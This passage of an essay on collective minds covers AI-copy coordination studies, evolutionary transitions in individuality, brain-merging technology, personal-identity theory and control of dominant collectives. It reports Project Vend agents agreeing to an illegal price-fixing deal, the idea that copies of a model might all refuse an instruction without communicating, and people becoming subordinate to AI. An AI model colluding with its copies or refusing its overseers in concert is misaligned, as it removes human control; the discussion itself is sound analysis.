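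Copies do worse when they have to fit their work together. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 requests from different developers that affected the same piece of code. Some requests clashed unless the agents found a design that suited both. A single agent with both requests found one 62% of the time, while two agents who did not know about each other did so only 16% of the time. Much of the difference is presumably because the single agent knew what both developers wanted. But letting the two agents message each other closed only a small part of the gap. They read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, earlier saw agents running older models break explicit promises to each other. Hanson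 had warned that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly, and these copies are a good example.

### Firms staffed by copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about copies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from January 2025. He imagines a version of Google in which copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers and do not pursue their own interests at the firm's expense. A central mind would absorb what specialised copies learned. If that worked, it would answer Hanson's objection that nobody can merge copies once they have adapted to different jobs. Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling such a firm, because its managers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing.

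In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a shop in the company's offices and kept giving things away, so the researchers appointed a second agent, running the same model, as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents were also willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such deals. Anthropic thought the chief executive shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because it was the same model, which suggests that copies are poor at checking one another's work. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

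Today's AI models differ most clearly from emulations in who decides to copy them. In Shulman's market, a lineage earns wages, rents computers and decides to make more of itself, whereas the developer of an AI model makes those decisions and keeps the money. Competition still favours some models, mainly those that customers will pay for, but a developer can retire a popular model when a better one is ready. Copies of one model also work for rival customers, and may draft the arguments for both sides of a lawsuit. Training them to serve whoever is using them gives them different aims, whereas a superorganism needs an aim that all its members share.

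If training introduced a flaw, every copy would have it. *The Pando Problem* suggests that similar AI systems might act together without communicating. If each expects systems like itself to behave in a certain way, that expectation can become a reason to do the same. The essay offers this as an intuition and reports no experiment. The coding agents could not agree on a design even when they could talk, which is somewhat reassuring. But writing two halves of a program that fit together is much harder than refusing an instruction, and ten thousand copies could all refuse the same instruction without any plan.

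## How separate minds could become parts of one

Ten thousand copies of a model might all refuse the same instruction, but they would still be separate individuals. The cells of a human body are also copies, descended from one fertilised egg, yet we count them as one person. Their distant ancestors lived alone. Biologists use the term "evolutionary transition in individuality" for this kind of change, in which organisms that used to reproduce separately become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole.

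John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory of major transitions in 1995. They identified these transitions mainly by changes in how living things store and pass on information, and added that organisms that become parts of a larger unit often lose the ability to reproduce outside that unit. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics thought the eight transitions on their list had too little in common. The eighth, from primate societies to human societies with language, did not turn free-living creatures into parts of a larger individual. Many biologists have since concentrated on the transitions that did, such as microbes merging into the first complex cells, cells forming bodies and insects forming colonies.

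### What had to change

Bodies began when newly divided cells stayed attached to their parent cell. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains why these cells had no reason to compete. Evolutionary theory predicts that helping a sibling will spread when

*b* × *r*ₛ > *c* × *r*ₒ

where *b* is the number of extra siblings that the helper makes possible, *c* is the number of its own offspring that it gives up, and *r*ₛ and *r*ₒ are its genetic relatedness to siblings and to offspring. In a clump of identical cells, both kinds of relatedness are 1. A cell that gives up three offspring so that its sister cells can have four more therefore passes on more of its genes. In an insect family with one mother and one father, both are 0.5, and the result is the same. But if the mother takes a new mate, relatedness to the new half-siblings is only 0.25, and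 a helper has to produce more than two of them for each offspring it gives up.

Shared reproduction makes specialisation possible. A liver cell can specialise because its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. Worker bees similarly raise the queen's young, though their interests are less closely aligned than those of cells in a body. In many species of bees, ants and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and they are more closely related to these sons than to the queen's. Workers in some species stop one another from reproducing, which keeps the colony together.

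Even a body has to keep suppressing conflict among its cells. As cells divide, some mutate, and a mutant that harms the body by multiplying is a cancer. Biologists disagree about how much conflict there was when bodies and insect colonies first evolved. Bourke accepts Jacobus Boomsma's argument that the first bodies had none, but thinks the first insect colonies had some, for instance over which female would replace the founding queen.

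A group of copied minds would resemble a young body, since its members, like the body's cells, start out identical. A copy whose values drifted during a long job would be a little like a mutant cell. Minds with different origins would be more like the two microbes that merged into the first complex cell. The microbes were unrelated, so their merger could last only if each came to depend on the other's reproduction.

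### How outside conditions can hold a group together

Natural selection can hardly favour a trait for being useful to an individual that does not exist yet. *Design for an Individual* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Complex adaptations seem to require selection on the whole group, but selection can't act on the whole group until some of those adaptations hold it together.

One proposed solution is that the surroundings at first cause individuals to reproduce as groups. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a pond where microbes need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed carries a separate mat of cells. When a mat dies, cells from another mat drift over and start a new one, which resembles the mat they came from. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, even though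 the cells have not evolved to live as parts of a group.

Rainey also describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded the 30 communities that were furthest from an even mix and used two samples from each of the others to start 60 new ones. After 35 rounds, this selection had preserved yellow communities. When the researchers chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over everywhere.

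The experiment shows that selection on groups can overcome competition inside them, but not that the two strains became one organism, because the researchers imposed the rule throughout. Rainey expects continued selection to produce bacteria that hold the mixture together by themselves, but so far that prediction rests on mathematical models.

### People and AI as one evolutionary individual

Rainey thinks laws or customs could do for people and AI what the reeds did for the microbes. Suppose everyone had to carry an AI device, and parents had to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's. Families would then pass on pairs of person and device, even though the devices weren't encoded in human genes. If some pairs had more surviving children than others, natural selection would act on the pairs, and people might gradually become unable to live without their devices.

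Rainey accepts much of the comparison between AI and older tools, which people have always passed on without anyone thinking that a carpenter and a hammer are becoming one organism. But Rainey points out that an AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, which would let each adapt to the other much faster than people and hammers can.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey distinguishes three scenarios. In the first, AI systems never reproduce but last a long time and affect which people do well. He thinks today's large language models roughly fit this description, and that it would not by itself create a new individual. In the second, AI systems copy themselves, evolve and form partnerships with people. The third is inheritance from parent to child, which he considers the clearest candidate for creating a new individual. He calls the analysis speculative.

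He also suggests that businesses could begin to reproduce. At present they compete but rarely leave offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, training and decisions were all in software, someone could copy the software to a new place and hire people to work with it. Restaurant chains already do something like this with a manual. Competition would favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and these would probably keep the employees who followed the software's instructions.

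People might not end up in charge of such a partnership, even though they started it. One of the microbes in the first complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, though one historical case can't show how likely this is.

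### Objections from biology and engineering

*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of papers that included Rainey's argument and ended with one by the biologist Daniel McShea, who doubts that human societies are becoming individuals. He argues that, unlike cells, people belong to many overlapping groups, and that they can usually change jobs, whereas a liver cell can't become a neuron. People also show little sign of becoming simpler as their societies grow more complex. His most important objection is that societies mostly survive or expand instead of producing many daughter societies.

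Nejad Kourki (2025) develops this last point in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*. A tree does not become fitter just by having more cells, and an empire that doubles in size has not reproduced. Without reproduction, selection is unlikely to produce the complex adaptations that make a body one individual. Nejad Kourki also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that people learn from many others and from their surroundings, so cultural traits rarely have clear parents.

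These criticisms target theories about societies, and Rainey thinks it very unlikely that human groups will become like beehives. A person with an inherited AI would reproduce, because the person does. But Sterelny's point about parentage is still a problem. Most people today use models from a few companies, and a child who uses an assistant gets much the same model as the neighbours' children. The parents may pass on some settings and stored conversations, but the company replaces the model itself within a year or so.

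The process would also be slow for families. Rainey's bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, but 35 human generations, at about 27 years each, would take more than 900 years. Companies could copy themselves much faster, so the business version of the argument seems more urgent than the family version.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to the biological language. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that people who build a system are responsible for it in a way they are not responsible for evolution. She wrote this before Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg published an article in September 2025. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), their article suggested that growing dependence on AI might create a new individual. Bryson's objection is fair if "evolution" makes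 it sound as if nobody caused the outcome. But Rainey's scenario depends on laws and business decisions, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* says the result would depend on how societies governed AI.

### A new individual might not be a single mind

A beehive can reproduce as a unit without having one stream of thought. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, therefore asks what else a person and an AI would need in order to think as one. He sets out five levels of integration:

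| Level | What it involves | How common it is, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user could stop using the AI without changing how they think | Current tools |
| Support | The AI organises or retrieves information, while the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Stable routine | Each regularly adapts to what the other does | Emerging |
| Shared history | Records of past exchanges shape what both do next | Possible with AI agents |
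| One thinking system | Both maintain the same memories of events and can use and revise them in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

A driver who can't get home without satellite navigation depends on it heavily but shares no memory of the journey with it. At the highest level, a person's recollection would change the machine's record, which would in turn change what the person later remembered or inferred. Shi proposes testing for such effects over long periods.

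By this standard, the claim in *Instrumental succession* that people and AI are already merging seems too strong. The paper correctly points out that language models are made from human writing and reason in human concepts. But a library is also made from human writing, and its readers do not merge with it.

### Joining two brains

Sotala and Valpola consider mind coalescence, a much closer union in which whatever one human mind can consciously remember eventually becomes available to another. In their example, an economist and a physicist joined this way might notice that a problem in economics has the same form as one in physics. As separate people, neither would have thought to ask the other about it.

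Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In experiments, each half of a split brain can then seem to have its own knowledge, preferences and control of movement. Sotala and Valpola conclude from this that the fibres normally make the two halves into one mind, so enough artificial fibres between two brains might join two people into one mind.

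The surgical results are evidence, but psychologists disagree about what they mean. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say where an object had appeared on either side of their vision, and could answer with either hand, though they could not compare objects on opposite sides. The researchers took this to mean that the patients' perception was split but their consciousness was not. If so, cutting the fibres does not produce two minds, and it is less clear that adding fibres would merge two minds into one.

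Joining two brains would also be harder than dividing one. The halves of a brain develop together from before birth, whereas two adults have spent decades learning to represent the world differently, and no surgeon would know which neuron in one brain to connect to which in the other. Sotala and Valpola accept that the brain would have to learn what the new signals meant.

### How far current technology is from this

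In BrainNet, an experiment that University of Washington researchers published in 2019, three people played a simple game like Tetris. Two of them could see whether a falling block needed turning, and the third, who could not, controlled the block. Each of the first two answered yes or no by looking at one of two flickering lights, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. For a "yes", a magnetic pulse to the back of the third player's head made that player see a flash of light. Five groups made the right choice about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

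In BrainNet, players communicated from brain to brain without speech or movement, but each sender transmitted only one yes-or-no answer at a time. They could have sent the same message faster by touch. The experiment shows that a machine can carry a signal from one brain to another, but it provides almost no evidence about merging brains.

Implants carry more information. Neuralink's device, first implanted in a person in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. The table compares several connections with the low estimate for the corpus callosum.

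| Connection | Channels | How many times more fibres the corpus callosum has |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant, for hearing | up to 22 | 9 million |
| Implant in a 2006 study, for controlling a robotic hand | 96 | 2 million |
| Neuralink's implant, 2024 | 1,024 | 195,000 |
| Sotala and Valpola's rough minimum for merging | at least 1 million | 200 |

The number of electrodes in an implant rose from 96 to 1,024 in 18 years, doubling about every five years. At that rate, implants would reach a million channels in the 2070s and match the number of fibres in the corpus callosum in the 2110s. Two devices are a poor basis for a forecast, and AI could speed up the engineering considerably. One electrode can also pick up or stimulate several neurons, so electrodes and nerve fibres are not equivalent. But even an implant with a hundred times as many electrodes as Neuralink's would have only about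 one channel for every 2,000 fibres.

Most implants also carry signals in only one direction. Neuralink's first users moved a computer cursor, which only requires signals to leave the brain, while a cochlear implant only sends signals in. Merging two minds would require signals to travel both ways in both people at once, for years.

The nearest natural example is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006 with their heads joined and a bridge of tissue between their thalamuses, which relay information from the senses. Their family and doctors have reported that one can sense some of what the other sees or feels, but the sisters have separate personalities and can disagree. Most of the evidence comes from reports and informal tests, but it suggests that two people can share sensations without becoming one person. A much larger connection, between the parts of the brain involved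 in planning and memory, might have a different effect.

### An artificial cortex, or emulation first

Sotala and Valpola think a direct link would be a poor way to merge, even if it worked. A biological brain seems able to support only one focus of conscious attention, so two joined people could think about only one thing at a time. If someone later cut the link, neither would have access to what the other knew.

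They prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, the cortex. Each person would first get used to their own device, probably over months or years. The devices could then connect through a standard interface, much as two strangers can talk right away if both already know English. An exocortex might also keep several trains of thought separate while letting them share one memory. As the original brain aged, the device might take over more and more of its work.

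This plan assumes that the whole cortex processes information using variations of one method, so engineers would need to copy only that method. Some evidence supports this. When researchers redirected nerves from the eyes of young animals to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, it developed a map of what the animals saw. People who wear a display that turns pictures into tingling on the tongue can come to experience the tingling as something like sight.

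Sotala and Valpola also assume that attention works by competition. If you see a blurred shape and hear a bark, the region that processes sound supports the interpretation "dog" in the one that processes sight, and soon much of the cortex is representing a dog. Computer simulations of such competition reproduce many features of human attention. An exocortex would become part of the mind if it had enough connections with the brain for each to influence the other in this way. Finally, they assume that the brain can transfer memories into new tissue, as it does when memories first formed in the hippocampus move to the cortex.

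All this suggests that brains adapt well to new inputs. No one yet knows whether they would accept a machine as part of themselves, or whether memories would move into it.

The remaining option is to emulate both brains first. Connecting them would then require only changes to software, with no surgery and no limit on the number of channels. But nobody can emulate a human brain, and the editor would still have to work out which connections to add. Emulation would make mistakes easier to undo, because the editor could test a merger on copies. Sotala and Valpola expected the exocortex to arrive first, since prostheses for memory and movement have medical uses and will attract funding anyway.

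### Why people might feel pressure to merge

Sotala and Valpola's most worrying argument is about competition, and it doesn't require anyone to force a merger on anyone else:

1. Merged minds have some advantage, such as sharing knowledge quickly or being unable to betray each other.
2. Some minds care little about remaining distinct, so they are more willing to merge.
3. These minds earn more and can pay for more copies of themselves.
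4. Eventually a large part of the population is indifferent to personal identity, and the rest have to compete with it.

The first step is uncertain, because two people who merge into a mind with one focus of attention can do only one job where they used to do two. An employer would do better to hire them separately unless the merged mind is more than twice as productive as the average of the two. That seems unlikely in lorry driving, but it could happen in work that depends on combining knowledge. On some coding tasks, for example, one AI agent with both developers' requests did far better than two agents with one request each.

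The third step works as it does for copied minds, so it applies mainly to emulations. Sotala and Valpola point out that wages have little effect on how many children people have. A highly paid lawyer may have no children, while a minimum-wage worker may have three. The children of two lawyers with linked brains also would not be born with linked brains.

People with biological brains could still come under pressure to merge, because they can imitate one another. If half the lawyers in a city shared their knowledge through implants and won most of their cases, the others would have to join them, accept less money or find different work, even if they still cared about their identity. Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict merging so that people who want to stay separate can still earn a living.

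They suggest that, in the longer run, merged minds might resemble bacteria, which readily take up useful genes from one another. Minds might share memories in the same way. A person could publish her knowledge of Finnish law, and thousands of others could absorb it along with some of her past. If nearly everyone held the same memories, only their goals would distinguish them. Minds with compatible goals could merge easily. One that wanted to protect Finland's economic interests might agree to join one that favoured Sweden's, and each would then pursue both countries' interests. A mind whose only goal was to copy itself might outgrow all the others.

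This last stage is almost entirely speculation. It requires a way to copy memories without copying the values of the person who formed them, and Sotala and Valpola list that as an open question. It may not be possible, because someone who absorbed a nurse's memories of twenty years on a cancer ward might well come to care about different things.

### Reasons to refuse

Many people would not want to merge even if they would benefit. Some would think that merging would end their existence, and philosophers disagree about whether it would. Others would have conflicting goals, or would discover a conflict too late. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote their cause, study it together, and find that one of them is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

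Merging two minds would also affect other people's privacy. A doctor who joined her mind to her husband's would give him her patients' secrets without their consent. Distrust could deter mergers even more. Among emulations, an enemy might build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival group. Each side would want to inspect the other before agreeing, but a thorough inspection might reveal most of what the merger was supposed to share.

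Current law answers few of the questions that merging minds would raise. If two people merge and one of them owes money, it isn't clear whether the merged mind owes it, or who owes it if the two later separate. Courts would also have to decide what counts as consent and whether merging someone by force is murder. A government could ban merging, but Sotala and Valpola doubt that a ban would hold if merging brought large economic or military advantages and was hard to detect.

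People might be more willing to merge minds if they could try it for a week. Sotala and Valpola don't know whether two merged minds could separate, or whether separating would cause serious damage after a certain point. A short trial might be reversible but reveal little, because the brains would need months to learn each other's signals. By the time the pair knew what being merged was like, it might be too late to separate.

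## Whether the loss of individual identity would be bad

Suppose Albert and Bob connect their brains through implants, and after a few years they share a single stream of thought. The resulting mind, Albob, controls both bodies and remembers both childhoods. Sotala and Valpola, who came up with the names, thought Albob might well feel that he was both men. He would probably tell their families that nobody had died. But his feeling sure wouldn't settle whether Albert and Bob had survived, since people can be sure of who they are and still be wrong.

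To ask whether Albert has survived is to ask whether Albert and Albob are literally one person, however much Albert has changed. How much Albob resembles Albert doesn't help answer this. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike but are still two balls.

### Whether anyone has died

The main theories of personal identity give different answers:

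| Theory | What happens to Albert and Bob |
|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Both live on as Albob |
| Psychological continuity with a uniqueness condition | Both cease to exist, and Albob is a new person |
| Overlapping lives | Both live on, and Albob is two people |
| Bodily theories | Both live on, as two organisms with one mind between them |

On the simplest psychological theory, a later person is you if that person's memories, beliefs and character descend from yours through an unbroken chain. Albob, the person formed by merging Albert and Bob, passes this test for both men. But if Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, then Albert is Bob, even though they were two people before the merger. Pruss (2018) considers whether they could have been one person all along, present in two places, and finds that this leads to absurdity. He also considers whether only one of them survives and nobody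 can tell which. That would require some fact about identity beyond memories, brains and bodies, which the theory was meant to avoid.

Many philosophers therefore add a uniqueness condition. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) sketched a version in which an earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else living at the time of either is continuous with the other. Albert and Bob lived at the same time and are both continuous with Albob, so neither meets the condition. The condition has to cover predecessors as well as successors. If it only required that Albert have no more than one successor, both men would count as the same person as Albob, and the contradiction would return. In *Non-branching personal persistence*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that earlier versions of the condition are inadequate and proposes a new one.

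Any such condition makes one person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If the link had wiped Bob's mind and filled his brain with Albert's memories, Albert would have gained a second body. But because Bob's memories survived too, Albert ceases to exist.

The philosopher David Lewis avoided this result by treating a person as a whole life made up of stages. Uzquiano explains in *Survival and Identity* that, on this view, psychological continuity links the stages, while identity relates whole lives. Albert and Bob are like two roads that merge and continue as one. Neither life ends at the merger, but from then on Albob is two people who share every thought, and it is hard to say whether he should have two votes.

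On bodily theories, a person is a living organism. A link between two brains kills neither organism, so Albert and Bob are both still alive. If surgeons had moved half of each brain into a third body, the answer would be different, even if Albob felt exactly the same. Critics object that if someone moved your brain into another head, you would seem to go with it, but these theories imply that you would stay behind with an empty skull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, defenders generally admit that this is awkward but think other facts outweigh it. For example, most people believe they were once a foetus, and a 12-week-old foetus has no psychology for theirs to be continuous with.

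These theories hardly ever disagree about real people, because a person's body, memories and character normally stay together. Everyday experience therefore can't show which theory to follow when those things separate. Chalmers (2014) reports in *Mind Uploading* that, in the 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cited, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Of those with a psychological view, 67% thought that a person would survive the machine that rebuilds people elsewhere, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

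Merging slowly is not clearly safer than merging all at once. Chalmers thinks gradual change is the safest way to move a mind into a computer. If a machine replaced 1% of a man's brain each month, he would seem to be the same man after every step, and so after a hundred of them. But suppose Albert and Bob add 1% of the connections between their brains each month until they become a single mind, Albob. Each man seems to survive every step, so the same reasoning implies that both are Albob, and therefore that Albert is Bob. Either one of the small steps ended somebody's existence, or two people can share one mind, or survival is a matter of degree.

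### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit thought survival was a matter of degree, and that identity was not worth caring about for its own sake. He argued for this from an imaginary operation in which one person divides. With Albert as the patient, it goes like this:

1. If surgeons moved Albert's whole brain into a new body, he would survive.
2. People have survived with half of their brain destroyed, so Albert would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
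3. Now suppose surgeons move both halves, each into its own body. Each of the two resulting people is related to Albert exactly as the one survivor was in step 2.
4. Albert can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. So he is neither.
5. But his relation to each contains everything that mattered in step 2. What matters in survival is therefore not identity.

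Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He thought that regarding this operation as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled one's remaining years as death, except that with the operation the extra years are lived at the same time.

It is less clear whether people survive merging than whether they survive dividing. Albob can keep all the memories of both men, but not all their desires. In Parfit's example, a man who always votes Labour merges with one who always votes Conservative, and the result is a floating voter. Parfit concluded that this would not clearly be survival, but would not clearly be a failure to survive either. He also pointed out that many people welcome treatments that change their character, and that two people could choose each other for a merger as carefully as for a marriage.

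This is more reassuring when two people merge than when many do. Suppose everyone is either for or against each of a thousand things, at random and with the same strength. Albert and Bob will disagree about half of them, so Albob will be indifferent to about 500. If a hundred people merge and their desires average out, the typical strength of a desire falls to about a tenth of what it was (1/√100). Even if one member had cared passionately about whales, the merged mind might only mildly prefer that they exist.

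Parfit's drug example also applies in reverse. If Albert and Bob each have 40 years left, merging into Albob reduces the total they have to live from 80 years to 40. So something may be lost even if neither man dies. An implant that kept several trains of thought going at once might avoid this loss.

People who think we are organisms reject step 1, since on their view a transplant only moves an organ. Parfit accepted that he would need a different example to persuade them. *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario* (Muñoz-Corcuera 2024) objects to step 5, arguing that anyone who wants to defend the importance of identity should deny that what matters may be present after a division. They must then explain why a relation that was good enough when one half survived is no longer good enough when both do. Lewis's theory offers a way to avoid this difficulty, because if two overlapping people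 were there all along, each of them survives the operation and identity can still matter.

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* summarises Christine Korsgaard's objection, which is that the different drives inside one body have to settle on a single plan of action, so each of us has to be one agent whatever the metaphysics. This is a good reason for Albert to think of himself as one person while he has a body to himself. But it doesn't count against Albob, who has two bodies and one plan. Korsgaard also accepted that technology could change which unit has to act as one.

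Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find it hard to believe his own view that being replaced by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. That doesn't make the view false, but his argument seems a shaky basis for risking a life, especially in a merger, where he thought the case was weaker than for division.

### Losing a person, losing autonomy and losing variety

If Parfit is right, the loss of a person may matter less than it seems. A merger could also take away people's autonomy (control over their own lives) or make them more alike, and his argument doesn't address either possibility. If an implant let Bob overrule all of Albert's decisions, Albert would still exist and would have good reason to object. If everyone freely took advice from the same AI model, people might become much more alike while each stayed alive and in control of their own life. If Albert and Bob merge willingly,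 two people may cease to exist without either losing control against his will, and the world's variety will hardly change.

These losses are easy to confuse because the best-known fictional hive mind, the Borg of *Star Trek*, inflicts all of them at once. Danaher and Petersen think the Borg make people too quick to reject hive minds. They describe two ways in which members can unite. In rational unity, members share beliefs, intentions and plans, as members of a good team partly do. In phenomenological unity, they share experiences, so a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. They defend even the extreme case, in which the members have dissolved into the whole, as one desirable future among several.

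They first argue for keeping an open mind. Many Europeans in the late 1700s approved of slavery and thought women should have fewer rights than men, so our own moral views, including our attachment to the individual, may also be wrong. That is fair, but people came to reject those earlier views by taking more individuals seriously, which makes the change an odd precedent for giving individuals less weight.

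Danaher and Petersen's positive case starts with intimacy. Lovers and friends want to know each other's minds, and a merger would remove the last barrier. But Albob can't be intimate with Bob, just as Bob couldn't be intimate with himself before the merger. Danaher and Petersen reply that it is debatable whether intimacy needs separate people, and that looser unions could keep some separateness. The second reply seems much better, because part of what people value in love is that somebody else, who could have chosen otherwise, cares about them. If Albert has a wife, the merger would also leave her married to someone with Bob's memories, without her consent.

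Danaher and Petersen also argue that hive minds would solve more problems, since scientific discoveries increasingly need large teams. This supports closer cooperation, but not necessarily merging. Bob may catch a mistake in Albert's sums because he thinks differently, whereas Albob is more likely to repeat a mistake when he checks his own. Several small teams of AI agents beat one large team, perhaps for a similar reason. Dissent can also help catch mistakes, which is a reason to preserve variety even if merging kills nobody.

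They also argue that individualism makes people selfish. Parfit wrote that once he stopped believing in a deep separate self, he felt less imprisoned in his own life, and Buddhists have made similar claims for much longer. But Parfit got this benefit from philosophy, without merging with anyone. Albob would no longer favour Albert over Bob, but he might be just as selfish towards other people.

Finally, they argue that a hive mind could have a meaningful and perhaps very long life, just as companies can outlive their founders. This would be a consolation to Albert only if he still existed to enjoy that life, or if Parfit is right that whether he still exists doesn't matter.

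Merging would also make it hard to assign responsibility for past actions. Suppose the police discover that Albert robbed a bank before he merged with Bob. If both men live on as Albob, imprisoning Albob punishes Bob for something he didn't do. If both are gone, it punishes a new person who remembers the robbery but didn't commit it. Letting Albob go would make merging a good way to escape justice. *Merging Minds* argues that prominent accounts of collective agency and responsibility can't accurately describe the relationships that mind-merging technologies would create. List and Pettit's account of group agency, for example, starts from members who each have their own judgments, and Albob has no such members.

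### Whether the group itself could count

A group might deserve moral concern for its own sake if it had experiences. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that "if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious". Materialists think a brain is conscious because of how its physical parts work together. The United States also has a huge number of parts that exchange information, and it responds to its surroundings and keeps track of its own condition. Schwitzgebel thought it would be prejudice to deny that the country could be conscious just because its parts are people with gaps between them.

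Many people would take this as a reason to doubt materialism. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the population of China imitating a brain, with each person acting as a neuron, and he doubted that the nation as a whole would feel anything. Chalmers points out that no "consciousness meter" exists to settle such questions. He leans towards the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. On that view, a group could be conscious if it had the right organisation, but nobody knows what that is. The case that Albob is conscious is much stronger, because his thoughts run through two human brains with dense connections between them.

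Danaher and Petersen suggest that if Schwitzgebel is right, nearly all of us already belong to hive minds with unified experiences. This doesn't seem to follow. A neuron doesn't feel its owner's headache, and a conscious United States could be angry while most Americans were asleep. The citizens would keep their own experiences and interests, and the country would be one more individual to consider. It might have an interest in its own survival, so if Czechoslovakia was conscious, its peaceful break-up at the end of 1992 might have harmed it. If a group is an agent but feels nothing, as may well be true of companies, its break-up would matter only for its effects on others.

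Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that communist regimes already tried something like a hive mind and caused vast misery. They reply that those regimes wanted equality and an end to capitalism, not a group mind, and that the technology for a real one didn't exist. But rulers have often told people to make sacrifices for the good of the whole, and a ruler could claim to speak for a group mind even if there wasn't one. If people came to accept that their country had feelings of its own, somebody would have to report those feelings, and citizens would have no way to check the reports.

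### Consent and the lack of a way back

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should have to join a hive mind against their will, at least while most people still live as individuals. Some critics doubt that anyone could validly agree to join, just as many people think nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that a slave loses freedom but keeps a sense of self, whereas someone who dissolves into a hive mind no longer has a self that could be unfree. They find voluntary euthanasia a closer comparison, and argue that if a person can consent to euthanasia, they can also consent to joining a hive mind.

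The comparison with euthanasia may make merging seem easier to justify than it is. People who ask for euthanasia usually want to end great suffering, and they know that they are choosing death. Albert may be healthy, and he may agree to merge only because he believes that he will survive as Albob. If the uniqueness condition is right, he will cease to exist, which he did not consent to. To get his informed consent, a doctor would first have to establish whether he would survive, and philosophers have disagreed about personal identity for centuries.

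Merging people by force would be wrong on any of these theories. If someone merged Albert and Bob against their will, this might be murder on a theory where they die and more like kidnapping on a theory where they survive, because they would still have lost control of their lives.

Irreversibility matters even if merging is probably harmless. Suppose that when two individuals merge, there is a 90% chance that each year of life becomes one unit better and a 10% chance that it becomes five units worse. Over 40 years, a permanent merger has an expected value of 40 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 16. If the pair can find out after a year how the merger has gone, and separate if it has gone badly, the expected value is 0.4 for the first year plus 39 × 0.9 for the rest, or 35.5. With these invented numbers, joining is a good bet either way, but being able to leave more than doubles its expected value.

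The calculation depends on somebody noticing if things have gone badly. Someone who makes an ordinary mistake, such as a bad marriage, is still there to regret it. If merging destroyed Albert, he couldn't say so, and the only witness would be Albob, who owes his existence to the merger and may be delighted with it. Albob's happiness would be good evidence that being Albob is pleasant, but we could infer little from it about whether Albert had lost anything. The same problem would apply to the reports of a million contented merged minds, and if everyone had merged, nobody would be left to compare the two ways of living from the outside.

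Danaher and Petersen think it may be wise to insist that people try moderate degrees of union before any irreversible step, and Parfit suggested a "trial fusion". A trial works best while there are still two people who can each say whether they like it. Once Albob exists, ending the trial raises the problem of division. If the uniqueness condition is right, cutting the link would end Albob's existence, just as creating it ended Albert's and Bob's. Even if Albert and Bob had signed a contract to separate after a year, Albob could reasonably object that he had never signed it.

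## Who holds power when a collective becomes dominant

If the merged mind Albob refused to separate, a court could still rule on the matter, because Albob would be one mind among billions. But no court could enforce a ruling against a collective that had grown stronger than every government and rival. The collective's actions would then depend on who directed it.

| Who directs the collective | Who can stop it | What happens if its aims are bad |
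|---|---|---|
| A few people | Those people, and anyone whose help they still need | Everyone else has to hope that the few relent, quarrel or die |
| Its members together | A majority of the members | Members will probably correct what hurts them, but have less reason to correct what hurts outsiders |
| No person | Nobody can stop it with an order, so people would have to cut off something it needs | Nobody is there to persuade, threaten or outlive |

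How safe it is for the members to rule depends on who counts as a member. Suppose a country of ten million people gives every emulation a vote. A lineage that can rent computers for eleven million copies of itself could win every election without breaking any law. Even members who share power fairly can adopt a plan that none of them wants, as the parish committee can when it votes issue by issue, though they can usually vote again next month.

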